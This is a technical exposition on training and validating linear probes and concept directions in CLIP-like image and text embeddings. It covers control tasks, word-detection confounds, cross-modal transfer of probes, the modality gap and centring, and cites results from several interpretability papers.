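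The coordinates of an embedding can have very different scales. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, found that in many CLIP image encoders a few coordinates are typically several orders of magnitude larger than the average. Researchers can standardise the embeddings by subtracting each coordinate's training-set mean and dividing by its standard deviation, $\sigma_j$. This does not affect whether a linear classifier can separate the classes, but it changes the weights. A weight $\tilde w_j$ learned on standardised data corresponds to $w_j=\tilde w_j/\sigma_j$ in the original space, so researchers need to convert the weights before comparing the probe with any other direction.

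Regularisation matters because a linear probe on 512-dimensional embeddings can fit any labels on up to 513 training examples, unless the examples happen to line up in a special way. Perfect training accuracy on a small set is therefore no evidence for a concept. The usual remedy is to add a penalty $\lambda\,w\cdot w$ to the logistic loss and choose $\lambda$ on a validation set. The penalty also changes the probe's direction, so two probes can differ in direction only because they were trained with different values of $\lambda$. With balanced classes and a very large $\lambda$, the weights point along the difference between the class means. With a tiny $\lambda$ and separable classes, they approach the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes.

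Theodoridis and colleagues trained each probe ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation of its accuracy. The standard deviation averaged 0.02, but it reflects only the randomness of training, because every run used the same test images. In the two-class tasks, each test set had 100 images. At 90% accuracy, sampling 100 independent images gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, or a 95% interval of about ±6 points. Images of the same street are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. Resampling by street or by dog, with all images of each kept together, gives a more accurate interval.

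To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, Theodoridis and colleagues rescaled accuracy $a$ by the chance level $a_0$:

$$a'=\frac{a-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

An accuracy of 60% with five classes and one of 75% with two classes both become 0.5.

### Ways of extracting a direction

Researchers can obtain a concept direction from labelled examples, from text prompts, or from prompts combined with a fitted map. In the table, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean embeddings of examples with and without the concept, $\bar y$ is the mean embedding of a concept's prompts, and $\mu_T$ is the mean embedding of a broad sample of texts.

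| Method | Direction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | Weights $w$ that minimise the logistic loss plus $\lambda\,w\cdot w$ | Labelled embeddings |
| Concept activation vector | Weights $w$ of a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine | Examples with and without the concept |
| Difference of class means | $\mu_+-\mu_-$ | Examples with and without the concept |
| One prompt | $\bar y_{\text{dog}}-\mu_T$, rescaled to length 1 | Prompts and a broad sample of texts |
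| Two prompts | $\bar y_{\text{dog}}-\bar y_{\text{cat}}$ | Prompts for both concepts |
| Text-to-Concept | A prompt embedding, compared with another vision model's mapped features | Prompts, and unlabelled images to fit the map |

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors together with a test called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). A user specifies a concept after training by collecting a set of examples. The test then measures whether moving a layer's activations $a$ along the concept vector $v$ would raise the model's score $f$ for some class. For each input, this sensitivity is

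$$S=\nabla f(a)\cdot v,$$

where $\nabla f(a)$ is the gradient of the score. The TCAV score is the share of inputs for which $S$ is positive. A score near 0.5 indicates little influence in either direction.

TCAV adds very little at the final embedding of a CLIP-like model. The zero-shot score is $x\cdot c_j$, where $c_j$ is the class vector from the prompts, so its gradient with respect to $x$ is $c_j$ for every image. The sensitivity $c_j\cdot v$ is therefore the same for all images, and unless it is exactly zero, the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. TCAV is more informative at earlier layers, where the gradient varies between images.

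### Why a probe's weights are not the direction of the data

A probe's weights are the best way to detect a concept, but they can differ greatly from the direction in which embeddings move when the concept appears. Suppose one coordinate rises when either a dog or grass appears, and another rises by the same amount with grass only. Subtracting the second from the first isolates dogs, so the best weights are (1, −1), but adding a dog moves the embedding along (1, 0). *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same situation in brain recordings, with a heartbeat in place of the grass.

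Their numerical example has class means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only on the first axis. Within each class, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.02&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The optimal weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, which gives (1, 2). The probe puts twice as much weight on the second axis, which carries no information about the class on its own, because it helps cancel noise on the first. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first axis alone, 0.04 for the second alone and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

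A covariance relation turns the weights back into a direction of the data. As *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it,

$$a=\Sigma_X w,$$

where $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance matrix of all the data, both classes together, and $a$ now stands for the pattern, the direction in which the data vary with the probe's score. The formula follows from the definition of covariance, since the covariance of $x$ with the score $w\cdot x$ is $\Sigma_X w$. In the example, $\Sigma_X$ has 3.27 in its top left corner, because the distance between the classes adds 2.25 to the variance on the first axis. Multiplying by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which lies along the first axis, as it should.

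This matters when comparing images and text because the two modalities can have different covariances. Suppose captions have the same class means as in the example, but no correlation between the axes. The optimal weights then lie along (1, 0) for captions and (1, 2) for images. The cosine between the two probes is 0.45, even though the concept moves the embeddings in the same direction in both modalities.

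Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested for this problem in image classifiers. They derived a concept vector from the covariance between activations and labels, which for a two-valued label reduces to the difference of class means. They then inserted known concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and measured how the activations changed. The difference of means was closer to the true change than the weights of a support vector machine at all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets, although the support vector machine separated the classes better.

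A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If dogs appear on grass more often than cats do, the direction will partly represent grass. A probe can learn to discount the grass if the training set includes enough dogs indoors and cats on grass. The difference of means is therefore the better estimate of a concept's direction only when the sets are well matched in other respects.

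### Directions from prompts

Uselis and colleagues treat prompts as linear probes and note that the same prompts have to work for many images, whatever else those images contain. This gives some reason to expect a prompt direction to be less tied to a particular background than a probe trained on a small set of photographs.

A raw prompt embedding also contains a component shared by all text embeddings, including their mean. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) averages the embeddings of several captions for each concept, subtracts the mean embedding of the 13,000 most frequent words in a caption collection, and rescales the resulting vector. It also subtracts an image mean from image embeddings and rescales them. Subtracting one prompt's embedding from another's removes the shared component without computing a mean, if both prompts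 use the same template.

Random and reversed directions are useful controls for a direction derived from text. *TMT* (2026) adapts CLIP to infrared pictures with a shift based on two text descriptions, one for each type of picture. On the main classification tasks, random directions gave an average accuracy of 46.1%, and a direction from the bare names of the two types gave 46.6%. Fuller descriptions did better on every measure, and reversing the direction lowered accuracy to 40.2%. This drop is stronger evidence that the direction's content matters than the half-point difference between random directions and bare names, which is small for an average of three runs.

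### Text-to-Concept

Vision models trained without text have no prompt embeddings. In 2023, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, proposed borrowing those of CLIP. They passed ImageNet photographs through another vision model to get features $g_i$, and through CLIP to get embeddings $x_i$. They then fitted a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

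$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert Mg_i+b-x_i\rVert^2.$$

After this step, a user can compare any image's mapped features with the embedding of any phrase. For many pairs of models, such maps explained more than 60% of the variance in the target features, and about a fifth of the ImageNet training images was enough to fit one well.

The mapped models were good zero-shot classifiers. Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy on a task with 17 broad categories, but on handwritten and printed digits, most models did only slightly better than guessing. Moayeri and colleagues also tested a mapped ResNet-50 on 28 object attributes. The average AUC, the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, was 0.8. Results were best for parts of objects and worst for colours. In a separate colour test, most of the mapped models beat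 CLIP, but that test had only one plain patch for each of 11 colours, so a single patch changed the accuracy by 9 percentage points.

A map fitted directly to ImageNet's class labels did about 5% better on tasks close to ImageNet and about 11% worse on unrelated ones. Training on labels lets the map discard information that doesn't help predict those labels, so regression on whole embeddings is the better choice for studying concepts in general.

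Text-to-Concept uses only images to fit a linear map from a vision model's features to those of CLIP's image encoder, so the link between pictures and words comes entirely from CLIP. The method's success shows that a linear map can convert many networks' visual representations into CLIP's. It does not test whether CLIP's own image and text directions match.

### Control tasks and selectivity

High accuracy can come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity with a control task. ELMo, an early language model, gives each word in a sentence a vector, and they trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from that vector, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn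 these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

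All four probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe learned the random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Small hidden layers, weight penalties and, for parts of speech, smaller training sets all improved selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, did not reliably improve it. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

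Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to design them for whole sentences. CLIP-like models raise the same difficulty because they give one embedding for a whole image or caption. One workable substitute is to flip a coin for each object category and give every photograph and caption of that category the resulting label. Suppose a probe separates 20 kinds of animal from 20 kinds of vehicle with 98% accuracy, and a probe trained on coin-flip labels for the same 40 categories reaches 94%. The selectivity, which is the gap between the two accuracies, is only 4 points, so the first probe may be recognising the categories one by one.

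A probe can have low selectivity even when the concept is present. When 40 categories form tight clusters in 512 dimensions, a linear probe can learn almost any division of them, as it could with the arbitrary groupings of digits in the experiment by Bernardi and colleagues. Testing the probe on categories left out of training shows whether it has learned the concept. A probe that has learned "animal" should still recognise a kind of animal it has never seen, whereas no probe can predict coin-flip labels for unseen categories.

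Shuffling the labels of individual examples shows how high a probe's accuracy could go by luck with this amount of data. The researcher retrains the probe on shuffled labels many times. If none of 999 shuffled probes matches the real probe's accuracy, the p-value is 0.001. In matched sets, the researcher should swap labels only within each pair, so that the shuffled data keep the same structure. Shuffling cannot expose a confound, such as grass in the dog photos, because it breaks the labels' link to grass as well as to dogs.

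A randomly initialised encoder with the same architecture shows how much a probe can learn from the structure of the inputs and the network alone. Belinkov reports that probes can extract a good deal of information even from random features, so accuracy on a trained encoder should be compared with accuracy on random ones, preferably from several initialisations. Probes on surface features, such as colour histograms for images or word counts for texts, provide another baseline. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* includes raw pixels among its controls. If a colour histogram predicts "red" with 95% accuracy, an encoder's 97% on the same test set is little evidence that it encodes anything beyond colour statistics.

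A probe can pass all these tests and still detect something the model does not use. Theodoridis and colleagues found that in some cases a probe could read the answer to a question from a model's activations while the model itself answered wrongly. Belinkov also describes an experiment in which a probe could predict a property that the model had no reason to learn, because it was the same in every training example.

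### When a text probe only detects a word

Researchers often generate text sets from templates such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", so a probe can classify every text by a single word. Near-perfect accuracy then shows only that the embedding preserves that word, which almost any text encoder's embedding would do.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured how much explicit demographic words inflate probe results. They trained probes to read gender and other demographic attributes from six language models. When every sentence contained an explicit marker, such as "he" or "she", the AUC was close to 1.0 throughout. It fell to 0.55–0.75 in more realistic conditions, where many sentences had no marker.

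A better text set separates the word from the concept:

| | The scene has a dog | The scene has no dog |
|---|---|---|
| The word "dog" appears | "a dog on a sofa" | "a sofa with no dog on it", "a dog-eared book on a sofa" |
| The word "dog" is absent | "a spaniel on a sofa" | "a cat on a sofa" |

A probe that detects only the word is correct when the word and the concept are both present or both absent, and wrong when only one is present. With equal numbers of texts in each of these four cases, its accuracy is 50%. Texts generated from templates usually cover only the two cases in which word and concept agree, so they cannot distinguish a word detector from a concept probe.

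Combining several remedies helps address word detection. Synonyms and breed names test whether the probe generalises beyond one word, as long as some of them appear only in the test set. Paraphrases such as "a furry pet fetching a stick" omit the name altogether. Held-out templates prevent the probe from relying on a particular sentence frame, which is why Hai and Li used separate templates for training and testing. But changing only the template leaves "dog" in the sentence, so the probe could still be detecting the word.

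Moayeri and colleagues observed that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation. If a probe labels "a sofa with no dog on it" as a dog text, the embedding may be the problem, and retraining the probe may not help. The direction then represents the mention of a dog rather than its presence, though it is still useful for sorting ordinary captions.

Natural captions create the opposite problem, because many do not mention what the photograph shows. A picture of a dog may have the caption "Sunday at the beach". Hai and Li derive the highest AUC that a probe can reach when only a share $\alpha$ of the texts contains any evidence:

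$$\text{AUC}_{\max}=\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

Here $s$ is the distance between the two classes of informative texts, in units of their spread, and $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. The formula assumes that uninformative texts lie midway between the classes. When 30% of texts are informative, the limit is 0.755 even if those texts are perfectly separable. A modest score can therefore be due more to uninformative captions than to the encoder.

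A null result also depends on the sample size. By Hai and Li's approximation, a test with $n$ held-out texts needs an informative share of at least

$$\alpha^*\approx\frac{2.05\,(z_1+z_2)}{s\sqrt n},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are normal quantiles set by the tolerated rates of false alarms and misses. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of detection and $s=1$, about a quarter of 400 texts must be informative, or an eighth of 1,600. Below this level, "underpowered" describes a negative result better than "absent".

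### Whether "three" has one direction among images

The visual counterpart of a synonym test shows the same concept in unrelated types of image. Sonthalia and colleagues did this for "two" and "three" with digits, fingers, dots and spheres. They tested 46 vision encoders, of which 15 were CLIP-like and the rest had learned from class labels or from images alone. They also examined age in faces and hands, dogs and horses in different artistic styles, and seven changes of state, such as clean to dirty. They used between 30 and about 150 images for each combination of image type and concept value.

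Photographs rarely differ in just one respect, so Sonthalia and colleagues constructed approximate pairs. Within one kind of image, they matched each "two" with a "three" so that the total distance between paired embeddings was as small as possible. Each pair $k$ gives a displacement $\Delta_k$, the embedding of the "three" minus that of the "two", and the average displacement is the concept direction $v_S$ for that kind $S$. The consistency between kinds $S$ and $S'$ is

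$$C(S,S')=\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{t=1}^{n'}\cos\left(\Delta'_t,\,v_S\right),$$

where $\Delta'_t$ are the $n'$ displacements in $S'$. Within a single kind, they left each pair out of the average before comparing it with the direction. The baseline used random pairs from all the images for that concept, and a correction for multiple tests made the criterion stricter when there were more kinds to compare.

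Within one kind of image, consistency exceeded the baseline in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. Across kinds, it did so in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern "fragmented linearity": a model has a direction for the concept in each kind of image, but not always the same one. The share of significant results across kinds varied greatly between concepts:

| Change | Tests above baseline across kinds of image | Rank correlation across models |
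|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% | 0.89 |
| Young to old | 94.6% | 0.53 |
| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Ancient to modern | 81.7% | 0.57 |
| Bright to dark | 77.2% | 0.79 |
| Ripe to unripe | 68.5% | 0.38 |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% | 0.59 |
| Two to three | 46.9% | 0.68 |
| Cooked to raw | 44.7% | 0.51 |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% | 0.52 |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that directions carry over when the visual cues stay the same. A horse keeps its shape in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles indicate age in both faces and hands. Three fingers and a handwritten 3 share no such cue.

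The last column of the table compares models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For all ten concepts, models with more consistent directions within each kind of image also had more consistent directions across kinds. CLIP-like models tended to do well on both. For the step from two to three, a vision transformer trained on class labels failed to beat the baseline in 8 of 12 comparisons across kinds, while a CLIP model beat it in all 12. For clean to dirty, the vision transformer failed 11 times and the CLIP model once. Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim that consistency within kinds causes consistency across them.

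The directions also worked as probes on new kinds of image, and they worked better in models with more consistency across kinds. Sonthalia and colleagues set the threshold using the mean of five labelled images per class from the new kind, so the test measures only whether the direction carries over.

The near-universal success within one kind of image is weaker evidence than it looks. The average displacement equals the difference between the class means however the images are paired, so any consistent difference between the two sets, even an accidental one, can produce a positive score. The failures across kinds also call for some caution, because the changes of state had only 30 images per class in each kind, and a small sample can make a weak common direction hard to detect.

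Statistical significance is also a poor measure of how closely two directions agree. In the CLIP model with 12 successes out of 12, consistency was between 0.51 and 0.74 within kinds of image but only between 0.08 and 0.29 across them. Noise in the individual displacements lowers all these values. Dividing each cross-kind value by the within-kind value for the target images roughly corrects for this, and gives cosines between the average directions of about 0.15 for dots and fingers and 0.4 for dots and spheres. The same calculation for a SigLIP model gives about 0.26 to 0.7. An image-text cosine of 0.3 for "three" in the CLIP model would therefore be about as high as the cosine between two kinds of image.

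## Applying a probe trained on one modality to the other

Once an image probe has passed the checks on images, the most direct test of probe transfer is to apply it to captions and see whether it classifies them correctly.

### The procedure

1. Train a probe on image embeddings, and choose its penalty on validation images only.
2. Freeze its weights, bias and threshold.
3. Feed it the embeddings of held-out texts and score its answers against the labels.
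4. Train a second probe on text embeddings and score it on the same held-out texts.
5. Swap the roles of images and texts, then repeat everything with centred embeddings.

The held-out texts should not include captions of the training photographs. The means for centring should come from the training sets.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but without it the transfer score has no ceiling. Suppose an image probe classifies a balanced set of captions with 80% accuracy. That is close to the best possible if a probe trained on text reaches 85%, and much less impressive if it reaches 99%. With $A_{I\to T}$ as the image probe's score on texts, $A_{T\to T}$ as the text probe's score on texts and $A_0$ as the chance level, the share of performance that survives the change of modality is

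$$R_{I\to T}=\frac{A_{I\to T}-A_0}{A_{T\to T}-A_0}.$$

In the example, $R$ is 0.86 in one case and 0.61 in the other.

### Objects in photographs and captions

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* defined this test for CLIP-like models and ran it on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions and labels for 80 kinds of object. The researchers used a CLIP model with 512-dimensional embeddings and paired each photograph with one of its captions, giving 118,000 training pairs and 5,000 validation pairs. Each probe made 80 yes-or-no predictions, one for each kind of object. The labels came from the photographs, so a caption counted as positive for "fork" if the photograph contained a fork, even if the caption didn't mention it.

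The main measure was macro F1. For each object, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get a "yes"). Macro F1 averages this over the 80 objects, so rare objects count as much as common ones. An untrained classifier scored 0.04.

| Probe | Embeddings | Image probe on images | Image probe on texts | Text probe on texts | Text probe on images |
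|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Raw | 0.679 | 0.543 | 0.663 | 0.483 |
| Linear | Centred | 0.678 | 0.617 | 0.663 | 0.477 |
| Nonlinear | Raw | 0.716 | 0.614 | 0.683 | 0.593 |
| Nonlinear | Centred | 0.713 | 0.636 | 0.676 | 0.617 |

The linear image probe's score drops by 0.136 when it is applied to captions instead of photographs. Part of that drop is due to the captions rather than the transfer, because even a probe trained on captions scores only 0.663 on them. Centring the raw embeddings raises $R_{I\to T}$ from 0.81 to 0.93 and barely lowers the score on images.

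In the opposite direction, $R_{T\to I}$ is only 0.69, and centring has mixed effects. It cuts the linear text probe's loss on images from 0.157 to 0.066 and raises micro F1, which pools all the answers and so gives common objects more weight, from 0.532 to 0.578. But macro F1 falls slightly, perhaps because the centred probe ranks photographs of rare objects correctly but scores them below the threshold. Measuring AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, would settle the question and is useful in any transfer test.

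Before centring, the nonlinear probe trained on text scores 0.593 on images, against 0.483 for the linear probe. The captions therefore contained enough information to train a better image classifier than the linear probe.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* reports consistency, the share of yes-or-no answers that stay the same when a caption replaces its photograph. The linear image probe reached 96.4%, but even an untrained linear classifier reached 86.4%.

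The 86.4% consistency is well above the 50% expected from two classifiers that each predicted "yes" independently half the time. This classifier probably predicted "yes" for about half the labels, because its loss was 0.694, almost exactly log 2, which means its scores were close to zero. Its micro F1 is consistent with this. If a share $p$ of labels is truly present, such a classifier has a precision of $p$ and a recall of one half, so its micro F1 is $p/(p+0.5)$. The reported value of 0.0655 gives $p=0.035$, or 2.8 objects per photograph, which is about right for COCO. Most of the 80 objects are absent from any one photograph, but that doesn't explain the high consistency, because consistency depends only on the predictions and the classifier did not predict "no" for nearly every label.

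A better explanation is that the same random weights and bias produce both answers. For a given object, the scores are $w\cdot x+b$ for the photograph and $w\cdot y+b$ for its caption. If the bias and each weight come from the same random distribution, the correlation between the two scores is $(1+x\cdot y)/2$. The average distance between paired embeddings was 1.18, so $x\cdot y$ is about $1-1.18^2/2=0.30$ and the correlation is about 0.65. Two normal variables with that correlation have the same sign with probability

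$$1-\frac{\arccos(0.65)}{\pi}\approx 0.73.$$

This accounts for much of the excess over 50%. The rest could come from the particular random draw, because an untrained classifier produces almost the same output for a given label regardless of the photograph, and there are only 80 labels.

For trained probes, the rarity of positive labels raises the agreement expected by chance. If a probe marked 3.5% of labels as positive on photographs and, independently, 3.5% on captions, its outputs would agree with probability $1-2(0.035)(0.965)=0.932$. This is a stricter baseline than 86.4%. The observed 96.4% is 46% of the way from this baseline to perfect agreement, and the 98.4% after centring is 77% of the way.

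High consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Centring raised the linear text probe's consistency from 95.3% to 98.6%, while its macro F1 on images fell.

### Why the ImageNet results are lopsided

For a second test, the researchers trained a probe on 40 ImageNet photographs from each of 1,000 classes. They made the texts by inserting each class name into 80 templates, such as "a photo of the clean {class}".

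| Linear probe | Raw | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Image probe on images | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Image probe on texts | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| Text probe on texts | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Text probe on images | 49.5% | 50.5% |

The image probe is more accurate on texts than on the photographs it was trained to classify. The texts are easier because each contains the name of its class. The training and test texts also contain the same 1,000 names, so the text probe can reach 99.7% accuracy by recognising words.

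*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* attributes the weak transfer from text to images to the narrow range of the prompts. The prompts for one class lie close together, so many boundaries separate the classes almost perfectly, and training on the prompts can't determine which of these will also work on photographs with varied backgrounds and poses. Zero-shot classification supports this explanation, since Radford and colleagues reported about 63% on ImageNet for the same encoder, using the average of each class's prompts as weights. Optimising the weights on the prompts therefore produced a worse image classifier than averaging the prompts.

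However, narrow prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The linear text probe's $R_{T\to I}$ is 0.70 on ImageNet and 0.69 on COCO, where people wrote the captions. The two figures are based on different measures, but there is no sign in them that natural captions helped the linear probe. Natural captions may have helped the nonlinear probe, whose $R_{T\to I}$ is 0.82 on COCO and 0.68 on ImageNet.

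Later papers differ on whether text or images are the better training material. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) fitted maps between the embedding spaces of different models. Maps learned from class-level texts also worked on images, but less well than maps learned from images. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few learned vectors, on either the images or the captions of a web collection. Those trained on captions generalised better to the other modality than those trained on images. Which material is better therefore depends on which texts a researcher uses and what the trained component has to do.

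### Why a constant gap can drop out

Given the modality gap, it may seem surprising that a boundary fitted to images works on texts. Suppose every text embedding equals its image's embedding minus the same vector, $y=x-g$, and all images have the same component along $g$. A probe with a ridge penalty on its weights minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell\left(w\cdot x_i+b,\;c_i\right)+\lambda\,w\cdot w,$$

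where $\ell$ is the loss, $c_i$ is the label of image $i$, and the bias $b$ carries no penalty. With $\bar x$ as the mean image embedding, the score can also be written as

$$w\cdot x_i+b=w\cdot(x_i-\bar x)+b',\qquad b'=b+w\cdot\bar x.$$

Any component of $w$ perpendicular to all the centred embeddings $x_i-\bar x$ leaves every training score unchanged and only increases the penalty. The best weights therefore have no such component, which means that they lie in the span of the centred training data. The gap $g$ is perpendicular to that span, so $w\cdot g=0$ and

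$$w\cdot y+b=w\cdot x-w\cdot g+b=w\cdot x+b.$$

The probe gives a caption exactly the same score as its photograph, however wide the gap is.

The proposition in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* covers a narrower case, with a squared-error loss and no bias. It therefore needs two more conditions: the targets must average zero, and the image embeddings must average zero once their component along the gap is removed. Without these conditions, the probe can use the gap as a substitute for the missing bias. Say that images lie at 0.5 on the gap axis and texts at −0.5. Only 4% of images contain the concept, so targets of 1 and −1 average −0.92. If $\lambda=0.05$ and the second condition holds, the weight $a$ on the gap axis minimises

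$$(0.5a+0.92)^2+0.05a^2,$$

which gives $a=-1.53$. This lowers every image's score by 0.77, as it should when most answers are "no", but it raises every text's score by 0.77. Most captions without the concept then get a "yes".

Something similar probably happened on COCO. The researchers trained their probes for 25 epochs and mention no weight penalty, so nothing forced the component of the probes' weights along the gap to zero. Early in training, a probe has to lower almost all its scores, which it can do by changing its weights along the mean embedding as well as its bias. This would explain why centring improved transfer from images to text so much.

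### How well the assumptions hold

The proposition requires the gap to be the same for every pair. In CLIP on COCO, the gap between a photograph and its caption had an average length of 1.18 and an average cosine of 0.70 with the mean gap. This gives a component of about 0.83 along the mean gap and 0.84 perpendicular to it, so for a single pair the variable part is about as large as the constant part. Averaging over all the pairs for one object category removes much of this variation. The category gaps had an average length of 0.88 and a cosine of 0.94 with the mean gap, which leaves a category-specific part of about 0.30. For ImageNet classes, the length was 1.00 and the cosine was 0.83, which leaves a class-specific part of about 0.56.

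These leftovers say something about the concepts themselves. Write $\bar x_k$ and $\bar y_k$ for the mean image and text embeddings of category $k$, and $g_k=\bar x_k-\bar y_k$ for its gap. Subtracting the mean gap gives

$$g_k-\bar g=(\bar x_k-\bar x)-(\bar y_k-\bar y).$$

The right-hand side is the category's centred image vector minus its centred text vector. If the gap were the same for every category, the two centred vectors would be identical, and so would the concept directions. The proposition therefore assumes the match that many researchers want to test. It explains why the separation of the two modalities need not prevent transfer, but gives no independent reason to think that the concepts match.

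The other geometric assumptions hold to different degrees. Centred image embeddings were nearly perpendicular to the mean gap, with cosines of 0.00 ± 0.06. The mean image embedding, after removal of its component along the gap, had coordinates of 0.00 ± 0.02. Although each coordinate is small, 512 of that size make a vector about 0.45 long, nearly half the length of an embedding. A probe with a free bias doesn't need this mean to be zero, which is a good reason to include one.

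Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, add the variation between pairs to the model:

$$x-y=g+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with the same spread in every direction. They averaged the gap over groups of 100 pairs and found a length of 0.83 and a cosine of 0.99 between groups, which fits the constant part calculated above. Noise about 0.84 long does less harm to a linear probe than its length suggests, because only the component along the weights changes the score. If the noise spread evenly over 512 dimensions, that component would typically be 0.04. The noise vectors of different pairs had cosines with a standard deviation of 0.10, however, and even noise in 512 dimensions would give 0.04. A value of 0.10 corresponds to noise in about 100 dimensions, with a typical component of 0.08 along any one of them. Some of this "noise" must also be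 content, such as objects in the photograph that the caption leaves out.

### Centring as a remedy

Centring removes only the constant part of the gap. If transfer fails on raw embeddings but succeeds after centring, the two modalities differed by an offset. If it still fails, the probe's direction may be unsuitable for the other modality, or the texts may lack the information. On COCO, the linear image probe scored 0.617 on centred text, below the text probe's 0.663, so the modalities differed by more than an offset. Centring helps probes in particular; for retrieval on COCO, *TowerBridge* (2026) found no benefit from any variant of it.

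Centring can cause transfer to fail if the concept is more common in one modality's sample. Suppose the concept moves images and texts by exactly the same vector $v$, and 90% of the images but only 10% of the texts contain it. After centring, images with and without the concept lie at $0.1v$ and $-0.9v$, so an image probe trained with equal weight on both classes has its threshold at $-0.4v$. The texts lie at $0.9v$ and $-0.1v$, so the probe classifies all of them as containing the concept. Computing the means from matched image-caption pairs, or weighting the two classes equally when computing them, avoids this error.

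### Predicting image errors from text

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* trained classifiers on image collections with known defects, then used text to predict which groups of images the classifiers would get wrong. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The FairFace classifier was trained to predict gender from faces that matched the racial make-up of Montana, so only 0.3% were Black. In dSpritesV, a set of coloured shapes, all the training triangles were orange and all the squares were green.

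The researchers put every combination of attributes, such as a species and a place, into many text templates. They predicted the classifier's accuracy by averaging the probability it gave to the correct label.

| Dataset | Group | Predicted from text | Observed on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| FairFace | Black faces | 91.3% | 90.0% |
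| FairFace | White faces | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| dSpritesV | Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| dSpritesV | Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| dSpritesV | Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| dSpritesV | Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The text-based predictions are very good on Waterbirds. On FairFace, they correctly identified the group with the lowest accuracy, but accuracy differs by only a few points between groups. On dSpritesV, they identified the two serious faults but also wrongly flagged pink triangles, 98.6% of which the classifier labelled correctly. The paper counts pink triangles as a correctly identified error group because the training set contained no pink shapes.

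All four dSpritesV predictions are closer to 50% than the observed accuracies. The classifier evidently gave less decisive scores to texts than to images, which would happen if only part of its direction carries over to text. The predicted order of the groups is therefore more reliable than the predicted values. Across all the dSpritesV groups, predicted and observed performance had a rank correlation of 0.70. An auditor could check a few groups against real images before trusting the predicted values.

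Transfer can look absent because of how the texts are worded. On FairFace, using one bare list of attributes per group, scored by whether the classifier labelled it correctly, gave a rank correlation of 0.08. Using full sentences and scoring them by probability raised the correlation to 0.57.

Further training on texts about the error groups raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 32.3% to 55.6%, and on landbirds on water from 65.2% to 82.7%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell by less than a point. A method that uses attribute labels for the training images reached 73.7% on waterbirds on land. The text training raised accuracy on Black faces by only 0.8 points.

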